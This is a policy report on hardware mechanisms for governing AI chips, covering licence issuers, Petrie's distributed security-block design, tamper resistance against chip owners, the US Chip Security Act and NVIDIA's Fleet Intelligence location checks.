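Petrie's worry about chip makers refusing their own customers is one reason to prefer that a regulator issue licences. O'Gara and colleagues argue more generally that competition can lead companies to neglect safety and that governments are better placed to insist on it, though they leave open how licences should be issued. CNAS would let either a manufacturer or a regulator issue them.

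In Petrie's scheme, the owner applies to the regulator, which signs the licences, and the maker can distribute them from its existing servers. The maker can't approve a customer by accident, and the regulator doesn't have to run a large computer service. In the firmware design, however, the maker could still replace the regulator's key or remove the check by signing a new version of the firmware. Building the key into the circuits prevents this, but also removes the easiest way to correct a mistake.

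Several regulators could also share the decision. Suppose that three of them each hold a key, and that each one's signing system is out of service 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

| Signatures a licence needs | Keys a thief must steal | Regulators who must refuse to stop a chip | Time per year when nobody can get a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 | About 30 seconds |
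| Any two of three | 2 | 2 | About 2.6 hours |
| All three | 3 | 1 | About 11 days |

Petrie gives the example of requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. With three regulators, requiring all three signatures would give each government a veto over every chip. Accepting any one signature would protect owners from a hostile regulator, but the most lenient regulator could then license anybody.

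Such arrangements matter most between countries that don't trust one another. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that chips with a guarantee processor would have their most distinctive advantages in international governance. A related idea is to require several parties to approve each large training run, which Ansari rates as speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled who the parties would be or what happens if one doesn't answer.

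A regulator could limit the damage from a lost or stolen key by using different keys for different batches of chips. If one key covered a million chips and an attacker destroyed every copy of it, all the chips would become permanently useless. If the chips were split into 100 equal batches, losing one key would affect 10,000. Petrie also recommends encrypted backups in several places and hardware security modules, protected devices that sign messages without revealing the key. Backups guard against loss but give a thief more copies to target. With 100 batches, three regulators and three copies of each key, the regulators would have 900 copies to protect.

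None of these precautions would stop the key holders from treating one owner unfairly, so Petrie and colleagues see an advantage in general rules that apply to every chip. They also suggest a way to do without an issuer for some purposes. An owner could commit a chip to a rule for a fixed period, during which even the owner could not cancel the commitment and the chip could prove to others that it was in force. Two rival countries could each commit their chips on condition that the other did the same, and promise to renew well before the end so that neither was caught by surprise. This could work between governments that want an agreement, but not against smugglers, who would never make the commitment.

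Where officials do decide case by case, Petrie and colleagues would like them to be able to prove which licences they have and haven't issued. A regulator can show that it issued a licence by producing it, but proving that it hasn't issued one is harder. Location rules can also give someone the power of a licence issuer. If a chip works only when a trusted server confirms where it is, whoever runs the server can disable that chip by ignoring its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest sending the requests anonymously and letting chips use servers run by several countries.

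The film industry's licensing bodies, such as AACS LA for Blu-ray discs, already act as a kind of third-party authority. Rival companies evidently accept an outside body's keys and rules when they want to sell products that play the films.

But AACS LA has much less power over owners than a chip regulator would. When newer Intel processors no longer met the requirements for 4K discs, their owners couldn't play those discs, though their computers still worked. The founders of AACS LA also include companies that make or sell the affected products, such as Intel and Microsoft. These companies would lose money too if its system failed. A regulator wouldn't lose sales when chips stopped working, and owners would need courts or legislators to hold it to account.

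### What is ready in 2026

Ansari's April 2026 paper gives the broadest account of which mechanisms exist. Ansari reviewed policy and engineering research from 2022 to 2026 and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari grades each mechanism on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to working in practice. Some mechanisms have more than one grade because a simple version is ready and a stronger one isn't.

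| Grade | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records, power monitoring, physical inspections, suspending cloud customers, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers, attestation with existing commercial technology |
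| Requires R&D | Plausible, but with no working prototype | On-chip metering, off-switches, operating licences enforced by hardware, proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that several parties must approve, limits inside chips on communication with other chips |

None of the mechanisms that Ansari grades as currently deployable needs a new lock inside the chip. The closest to an operating licence is a cloud company's ability to suspend a customer's account, which is already widely used. It works because the cloud company controls the chips, so a regulator can't use it against an organisation that owns its chips. A suspended customer may also find a provider in another country.

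Ansari also matched the mechanisms to situations in which governments might use them. A government regulating companies on its own territory could do a great deal with cloud records, identity checks and account suspensions. Off-switches and on-chip meters would be most useful for a treaty between rival states, but are among the least developed mechanisms.

Even the deployable methods have had little testing against people trying to evade them. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. At that accuracy, a cloud company running 10,000 jobs would misclassify about 500, and possibly more if customers disguised their work. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use alone.

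The grades are one researcher's judgement, without an expert panel or independent review. Ansari chose the more cautious grade when sources disagreed, took estimates such as transistor counts from the proposals without checking them, and did not consider what the mechanisms would cost or who would support them.

If work began in April 2026, development and rollout would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034 on CNAS's estimates. In Ansari's scenarios, chip manufacturing becomes too widespread for such a mandate in about 2032 (pessimistic) or 2036 (optimistic). Ansari advises governments to fund the research now, but not to pass laws that assume the mechanisms already exist, because unenforceable rules would damage regulators' credibility.

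## Whether a lock can hold against the chip's owner

To break a chip's lock, its owner can take the chip to a laboratory, practise on spare ones and ruin as many as necessary. Nobody outside can see or stop the attempt. Existing security features mostly guard against outsiders, who have none of these advantages. Ansari quotes RAND's warning that the security features in NVIDIA's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Companies that sell protected execution areas don't usually promise that these will withstand sophisticated physical attacks either.

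The equipment for physical attacks on chips is getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues mention scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them. Chip makers use similar tools to find manufacturing faults, so governments couldn't easily ban them. But the features on AI chips are also getting smaller and are buried under more layers of metal. This makes a particular circuit harder to find and reach, both for an attacker and for an inspector looking for a hidden alteration.

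### What the owner will risk

The 2024 CNAS report distinguishes three settings by how much an owner will spend on an attack and how much the owner fears discovery.

| Setting | How the owner behaves | Possible example | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and badly wants to avoid discovery | A cloud company with large government contracts | Existing security features, with current firmware |
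| Covertly adversarial | Spends heavily but still wants to avoid discovery | A developer that has agreed to limit its training runs and secretly exceeds the limit | Tamper-evident chips and occasional inspections |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and doesn't care about discovery | A government using smuggled chips | Tamper-proof chips |

The examples are illustrative, and the last column is an inference from CNAS's plan for a staged rollout. CNAS thinks that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and that tamper-proofing would reduce the need for visits.

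O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident chips from tamper-proof ones. A tamper-evident chip lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has attacked it, but does not prevent the attack. A tamper-proof chip withstands every relevant attacker, given their skills and budgets. A chip could therefore be tamper-proof against a smuggling ring but not against a government.

Tamper evidence is useless if nobody can examine the chip. In the reported Malaysian case, the buyer moved 2,400 chips to China after an inspection, and American officials would have learned nothing from a broken seal there. Locks on smuggled chips therefore need the strongest kind of protection, which is also the least developed.

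Ansari is more optimistic and argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect. For companies and well-funded private groups, breaking the lock only has to cost more than complying. For governments, an attack has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The comparison fits governments that have signed an agreement and admit inspectors, but not those that have bought smuggled chips.

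Some products are tamper-proofed. IBM, for example, has sold hardware security modules that delete their keys when someone tries to open them. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat while keeping tools out.

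The alarm also needs electricity, even while the chip is in a shipping container. One possible solution is to derive the chip's key from tiny physical variations in the enclosure. Cutting the enclosure would change those variations, so the chip could no longer reconstruct its key, even if the power was off during the cut.

Existing standards don't settle whether a lock can hold against the chip's owner. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for security modules, was not written explicitly with attacks by governments in mind. It calls for stronger specifications for a sealed module that would run AI models without letting anyone steal them. It gives a range of 18 months to four years for the development work, the same range CNAS gave two and a half years earlier.

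Another approach is to guard the building that houses the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes access controls, guards and inspections to ensure that monitoring equipment is installed and wired correctly. Inspectors wouldn't need to look inside the chips, and the system could in principle use existing hardware. Guarding the building takes away the owner's private access to the chips, but it works only if the owner agrees to the guards.

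### Unlocking one chip or all of them

Some attacks unlock only the chip on the laboratory bench. Others, such as the theft of the issuer's signing key, unlock every chip that relies on the same secret or shares the same flaw. An attack is worth its cost when

*F* / *N* + *c* < *V*,

where *F* is the one-off cost of developing it, *N* the number of chips, *c* the cost of applying it to each chip and *V* the value of an unlocked chip to the attacker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 works out at $36,000 to $50,000 each, so suppose that *V* is $40,000.

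If a laboratory has to spend $60,000 altering each chip, the attack doesn't pay at market prices, however many chips the attacker has. If instead stealing a key costs $50 million and using it costs $100 a chip, the total is about $20,900 per chip for 2,400 chips and less than $500 per chip for 140,000. The theft pays once the attacker has about 1,250 chips. A government that can't buy AI chips legally might value one at far more than its market price, and then even altering chips individually could be worthwhile.

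Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable government to alter thousands of chips individually. But large-scale physical work does happen when it is profitable. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. Rebuilding a card is much easier than altering circuits inside a chip, so the reports don't refute Ansari, but they do suggest that an attacker could find workers and workshops if a cheap method became available.

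Ansari worries more about someone secretly inserting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture, because it could then be in every chip from a production run. Petrie's answer, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is to audit the final design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. If 1 per cent of the chips had been altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

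1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

At $40,000 a chip, that would destroy $12 million of hardware. The inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest making chips in several designs, so that one successful method would unlock only some of them. They also note that customers replace AI chips every few years, and a maker can fix known flaws in each new generation. Attackers would then have to find a new method, although the older chips would remain unlocked.

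### The commercial record

Several commercial locks have failed for many devices at once:

- In March 2021, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the Ethereum mining limit from some RTX 3060 cards. It withdrew the driver, but copies had already spread, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.
- In September 2010, someone published the master key for HDCP, the encryption on display cables, which let others create keys that existing players and screens would accept. Intel, whose subsidiary licenses HDCP, confirmed that the key was genuine and threatened legal action against anyone who used it in a product.
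- Between 2018 and 2020, researchers disclosed flaws in Intel's SGX, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, that put the contents of protected execution areas at risk. Intel responded with updates for the affected processors.

Intel On Demand and IBM's activation codes are harder to judge. Both have been used commercially, but customers have had little reason to try to break them, so their use is weak evidence of how well they would resist a serious attack.

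These cases don't provide a failure rate for locks on AI chips. The mining limiter and HDCP protected fairly small sums per customer, mostly against hobbyists, small miners and people copying films. Someone with thousands of smuggled AI chips would have more money and a stronger motive, so similar locks would probably do worse. But the makers had less reason to spend heavily on these locks than a government would have with AI chips. NVIDIA's limiter also had to recognise what the owner was calculating, which made its task harder.

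A lock can fail through its maker's mistake. NVIDIA released a driver without the RTX 3060's anti-mining throttle, so nobody had to attack the chip in a laboratory. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* concluded that such systems are only as strong as their weakest link. An operating licence in firmware could fail the same way if the chip maker mistakenly signed a faulty version.

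The repairs also did little about devices already sold. NVIDIA required its revised limiter only on RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief For Crypto-Fatigued Gamers*. Intel could update SGX because many owners wanted the protection to work, but a smuggler would refuse any update that restored a lock. A regulator could normally refuse to renew a licence until the owner installed the update, but a chip with a broken lock no longer needs a licence to run.

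### Petrie's thousands of locks

Petrie accepts that his earlier firmware design could fail against a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point. His 2025 design removes that weakness by using thousands of security blocks, each of which controls a small but necessary piece of the chip's work. For example, a block might route data left or right according to the first digit of its address. Without a licence, the block stops working and the chip produces wrong results.

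Each block starts with an allowance of zero and cannot run until it receives a licence signed for a random number it has just generated from electrical noise. A valid licence adds to the allowance, which falls by one with each operation. The block stops when the allowance reaches zero.

Each random number is used only once, so an owner can't load an old licence again. Cutting the power doesn't help the owner either, because the block starts from zero and keeps no allowance that someone could save or restore.

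The numbers are 128 bits long, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, using two licences per block per day for five years:

10^6 × 10^3 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12 licences.

The chance that a new number matches one of these is about 10^−26. Petrie's paper gives ten times as many licences and a chance of 10^−25, which looks like an arithmetic slip. Either chance is negligible if the numbers are random. An attacker who could make the generator repeat numbers could reuse old licences, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of noise.

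The blocks hold only the issuer's public key, so an attacker who took one chip apart would find nothing that could sign licences for another. Anyone who obtained the issuer's private key could still unlock every chip that accepts licences signed with it, so protecting that key matters as much as protecting the circuits.

**Size.** Petrie bases his estimate on a published signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 per block. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

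10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is tight. Chips in payment cards need extra circuitry to avoid leaking information through their power use and to detect attempts to disturb a check. If these protections tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5 per cent of the chip, which a maker could probably accept. At ten times the original size, the blocks would take up 5 per cent, and the maker would have to give up noticeable computing power or use fewer blocks.

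**Why so many.** A defender normally has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie's design reverses this, because the attacker has to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose an attacker could bypass a block safely 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance of getting past all 10,000 would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000.

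That calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If all the blocks share a design flaw, someone who finds it could bypass 10,000 blocks almost as easily as one. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs. Some blocks would use a permanent counter instead of random numbers, and others would use different kinds of cryptography, including some meant to withstand quantum computers. A few would use no cryptography and only check whether a licence contained the right parts of a long stored secret. Petrie estimates that after five years of licences had revealed half the secret, an attacker would need about a year to guess a valid licence.

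The extra designs would give a chip maker more circuits to design and check. Ansari also notes that the blocks would be exposed across the chip, with no single hardened enclosure around them. Petrie and colleagues proposed a guarantee processor that would have such an enclosure, but breaking into it could defeat the whole lock.

### What an independent test would measure

Petrie's design exists only on paper. It is mainly meant to resist a secret, well-funded private project, for example one with a billion dollars, that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips. In CNAS's terms this is a covertly adversarial owner. Petrie also considers what he calls the ambitious case, a government that attacks the chips openly, may have helped to design or make them, and may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

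If the private project spent its whole budget on 10,000 chips, it could spend $100,000 on each, more than twice their value on the Fund's figures. Testers would therefore have to measure the cost of unlocking the first chip and then the hundredth. If the hundredth costs nearly as much as the first, the attack doesn't scale, but if it costs almost nothing, the attackers have found a flaw that the blocks share.

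They would also need to measure how much of a chip works when some of its blocks are still locked. Makers already sell chips with faulty parts turned off, so an attacker might settle for unlocking half the blocks. Having to unlock only 5,000 blocks instead of 10,000 would raise the chance of success in the example from one in 22,000 to about one in 150.

The test would also have to check whether the locks harm honest owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing in the locked position, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 per cent chance per year of at least one failure. An owner of 100,000 chips would then have about 1,000 affected chips a year, unless the maker designed the chips to tolerate a few failed blocks. Testers would also need to check that the blocks meet Petrie's requirement that nobody can use them to leak data, alter results or stop a legitimate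 chip.

O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, want much more testing of existing protections on the kind of chips used for AI. They suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component behaves as intended, for the most critical parts. A small security block would suit this better than a whole GPU. In 2024, CNAS recommended that the US government pay outsiders to look for flaws, starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in current AI chips' security features.

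Researchers could start without a chip maker's help by building the blocks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. This would test whether the licence check works and whether someone could trick it. But an FPGA has a different physical layout from an AI chip, so the results would reveal little about how well the blocks resist attacks with microscopes and ion beams. To test that, a chip maker would have to manufacture AI chips with the blocks inside and give some to people who would try to break the lock.

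## Whether makers, buyers and governments will adopt it

Even a lock that passes every laboratory test has no effect until chip makers build it into their products. As of early December 2026, no country appears to require an operating licence for AI chips. Location verification is much closer to adoption than operating licences. The US Congress will probably soon require it for advanced chips sold abroad, and NVIDIA has announced that some foreign customers must accept it even if no law requires it.

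### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers from both parties proposed the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That month, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025). The Trump administration was also interested in tracking chips. In August 2025, a senior official mentioned discussions about possible software or physical changes to them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

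The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion of the chip.

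Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. As in the July 2025 draft, timed signals and audits at the buyer's site would each qualify, and Commerce would choose among the options.

The Act also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so officials could hardly use this provision to require a lock that nobody has yet built. The wording also gives companies a reason to argue that a technique is infeasible. If location checks by signal were "potentially infeasible", as the Semiconductor Industry Association claimed, Commerce might have to accept inspections instead.

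Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance. An owner who knows the date can have the chips there that day, as the buyer in the Malaysian case reportedly did. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait. If smuggling continued at the rate the Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimated for 2024, another 140,000 chips would reach China in that time. The requirement also seems to apply only when a chip changes country or owner, so it might not cover chips already installed abroad.

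The Act's supporters want to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the US defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. But in 2025, NVIDIA led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a different chip measure from that year's bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House's 2026 version contained no comparable chip restrictions, so negotiators had to add them while reconciling it with the Senate's.

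On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the Act and two related bills in the defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that negotiators had changed the bills very little. Eastland's sources were anonymous, but Scott said at a public hearing the same day that his colleagues' export control bills should be part of the defence bill.

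| Bill | What it targets | Main effect, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling of chips sold abroad | Commerce must require location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| AI Overwatch Act | Sales to China, and Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Blocks sales of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months |
| Match Act | Equipment for making chips | Tightens limits on sales to China by companies such as ASML, after talks with allies |

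When Eastland reported this, the negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the whole package. The Act will probably become law, because the two versions of the bill had already been reconciled, and the White House usually lobbies for changes during that stage. Last year's reversal is a reason for some caution.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out.

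### Foster's plans for operating licences

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who once designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he was planning a bill with two parts. One would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips. The other would stop a chip from starting if it was not properly licensed under export controls, so the chip itself would check its licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, covers only tracking.

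In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. According to Infobae, each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

How much power this would give the government depends largely on whether the licences expire. A licence checked only once, when the chip was first installed, would stop someone who stole the chip from a warehouse, but it would not have stopped the buyer in the Malaysian case, whose chips were already running when inspectors saw them. Licences that needed renewing could have stopped those chips from working in China, though honest buyers would then also depend on the issuer to keep their chips running.

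Foster's 2025 plan concerned export licences. A bill requiring a licence to operate any advanced GPU could also apply to data centres in the United States, and American cloud companies that support tracking chips abroad might then oppose it.

Even if Congress passed such a law at the end of 2027, it would take years to have much effect. CNAS estimates that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years. If makers started work only when the law passed, the first suitable chips would arrive between mid-2029 and the end of 2031. A firmware version could come sooner but would offer less protection.

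Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could carry out the measures in the Chip Security Act, and recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation. The magazine published the interview on 12 November, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it.

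This is second-hand evidence from a politician who wants the bill to pass, but it became more plausible eighteen days later, when NVIDIA announced that it would require location checks for some customers. The company probably wouldn't have done so if it thought such checks were impossible. However, by Foster's account the conversation was about tracking chips, so it doesn't suggest that NVIDIA could easily build an operating licence or would agree to build one.

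### How Fleet Intelligence works

NVIDIA's location check is part of Fleet Intelligence, software that data-centre operators use to monitor large numbers of GPUs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had demonstrated the location feature privately and planned to make it optional, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. NVIDIA described the software at the time as a way to monitor the health and inventory of a customer's GPUs. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether this could prevent smuggling.

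The system works roughly as follows:

1. The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program can read data from the GPUs but not change anything.
2. The program collects figures such as power use, temperature, configuration and network delay.
3. The GPU signs the data using a certificate that NVIDIA built into it during manufacture. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese report that cites The Register, this lets NVIDIA identify each chip.
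4. The program sends the data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The customer can use the results to show BIS auditors which chips it has and where they are.

NVIDIA's tracking software locates a GPU from the time it takes to exchange messages with the company's servers. The GPUs contain no satellite positioning device, and the software has no remote off-switch, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

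How precise this has to be depends on the country. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A chip in Hainan could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than

3,600 km ÷ 300,000 km per second = 12 milliseconds,

so even a crude test could tell the two places apart. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A reply within one millisecond proves only that a chip is within 150 km of the server, which in Hanoi's case includes part of China. The servers would need to be closer, or the network faster. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, or 32 km, according to a study that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites. To prove that a chip was that close, the reply would have to arrive within about 0.21 milliseconds.

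NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but includes cryptographic attestation only for the last two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The omission of Hopper matters for smuggling. In 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had shut down a $160 million operation smuggling H100s and H200s, which are Hopper models.

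### From an option to a requirement

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers some of these companies, while CafeF reports that it covers all of them. NVIDIA gave no start date. It also said it would visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

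NVIDIA says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of what the company has sold, and smugglers may have taken more than that to China in 2024 alone. The figure also doesn't show how many customers wanted to prove where their chips were, because an operator might install the software to spot overheating GPUs.

A neocloud that wants more GPUs will probably install the required software to stay on good terms with NVIDIA, but a smuggler who already has the chips can leave it off. Huang explained at the Senate hearing that NVIDIA sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies, and that chips can leak out along the way (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). NVIDIA may have no contract with the company that ends up with the chip, so a rule for its own customers can't cover every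 owner.

In early October, NVIDIA told MIT Technology Review that the diversion of controlled chips was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. But on 3 December, Jensen Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained the company had complied with export controls.

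Between those dates, Huang resigned and was reinstated. He stepped down on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from NVIDIA, and returned 11 days later. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed over alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws, and Huang told the committee he had not believed it was diverting chips. Foster said the episode had increased his colleagues' support for location checks.

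Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), describes Fleet Intelligence as a technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a purpose NVIDIA had avoided confirming a year earlier. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that NVIDIA wanted to work with the government. His account of NVIDIA's safeguards doesn't mention operating licences, and the company has not withdrawn its objection to kill switches.

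### What location checks can achieve

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supports location verification with reservations. They expect it to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost they call "feasible but non-trivial". They also think the debate has paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

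One assessment compared ways to check where chips are, based on whether outsiders can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well the method resists tampering and how easily a regulator can repeat it. Timed signals and physical inspections were rated the most feasible. Signals were found to be more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, and than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to send chips in for examination. Signals are also more cost-effective than physical inspections and easier to extend as more chips go into use, because a server can check additional chips without an inspector travelling to each site.

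They recommend using both signals and inspections, with inspectors following up the leads that the signals produce. Suppose, for example, that a regulator checks a million chips each week and faults or power cuts prevent 1 per cent from answering. Those 10,000 chips are where they should be. If smugglers have taken another 2,400, fewer than one in five of the chips that don't answer is missing, so a missed answer alone is weak evidence of smuggling. But if all 2,400 came from one building and haven't answered for a month, an inspector would know where to go first.

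CSET's researchers want a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to run the servers, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest. If its own system shows that a large customer's chips are missing, the maker has to choose between reporting the customer and keeping the sale. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to a service that NVIDIA runs, so it doesn't meet this recommendation. Even if customers use the service to answer government auditors, the auditors would still be relying on NVIDIA's system.

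They also want one organisation to keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise, a computer maker might record selling a chip to a distributor, which might record selling it to a data centre that no longer exists. A signal from Shanghai is useful only if somebody knows the chip should be in Singapore. The organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

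For the first stage, CSET recommends letting each responsible company choose its own method. After a trial period, BIS could make the best methods compulsory or keep allowing a choice. The Chip Security Act's list of options would allow much the same approach. A company could choose inspections because they reveal less about its computers, and regulators could then compare the results with those from signal-based methods.

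### Easier exports for more secure chips

CNAS and *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* both proposed easier export terms for chips with better security, which would reward makers and buyers for accepting controls.

American policy has so far moved towards requiring security controls on chips without promising makers wider market access in return. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a security mechanism before they could be sold abroad. As reported, the AI Overwatch Act would block Blackwell sales to China whether or not the chips could prove their location. A maker would not gain access to the Chinese market by adding better security than the law required.

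Commerce has also begun to regulate how foreign data centres use chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, some shipments need a licence if the data centre supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries such as China. An operator can also need a licence to start using chips already on site to supply a Chinese company. In some circumstances, a government can therefore already require permission to use a chip after delivery.

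This is the closest thing in American law to an operating licence, but the chip does nothing to enforce it. If a data centre in Thailand rented 5,000 GPUs to a Chinese company without permission, the operator would be breaking the rule, but the GPUs would run normally and would be where they were supposed to be. BIS would have to learn about the customer from contracts, payments or an informant.

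NVIDIA has adopted this approach itself. It now asks neoclouds to promise not to install chips in restricted places or let restricted companies use them remotely, according to World Journal, which cites a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. NVIDIA also supports legislation to give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access. It can therefore accept fairly strict rules about who uses its chips, as long as people rather than the chips enforce them and the chips keep working.

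### Gaining markets or losing customers

Suppose a chip maker sells a million chips a year abroad, and adding location checks would let it sell another 100,000 in a new market. If all sales are equally profitable, the maker gains as long as it loses less than 10 per cent of its existing sales. Operating licences would require a larger reward, because more customers would probably leave if someone else could stop their chips. The government currently offers no new market in return, so a maker gains from volunteering only if it expects something worse otherwise, such as a stricter law or a ban on sales.

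NVIDIA seems to be in that position. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200 there under licence, so it has fewer Chinese sales to protect than a year ago. Eastland reports that it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. Congress was close to requiring tracking anyway, so making foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence cost NVIDIA little extra, and it let Huang tell senators that the company was already acting.

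A law also reduces a chipmaker's risk of losing customers to competitors. If NVIDIA alone required location checks, a neocloud that disliked them could buy from AMD. If the law required them of every American maker, the neocloud would have to buy from a Chinese company or do without. Foster said he hadn't asked NVIDIA why it didn't adopt tracking voluntarily, but the risk of losing customers could be part of the reason.

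Opponents think customers will find alternatives outside the United States, as satellite buyers did after Congress placed commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. According to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who voted for the change, foreign manufacturers then built a separate supply chain and advertised satellites without American parts. He fears the three chip bills will have the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

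The satellite case is better evidence than the general warnings about trust in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because it is based on what foreign companies actually did. But the 1998 rules required government approval for the satellites themselves, which is a heavier burden than reporting where a chip is. Huawei's growth is also little evidence about tracking. American rules already kept NVIDIA from selling its best chips in China, so Chinese buyers weren't choosing between a tracked chip and an untracked one.

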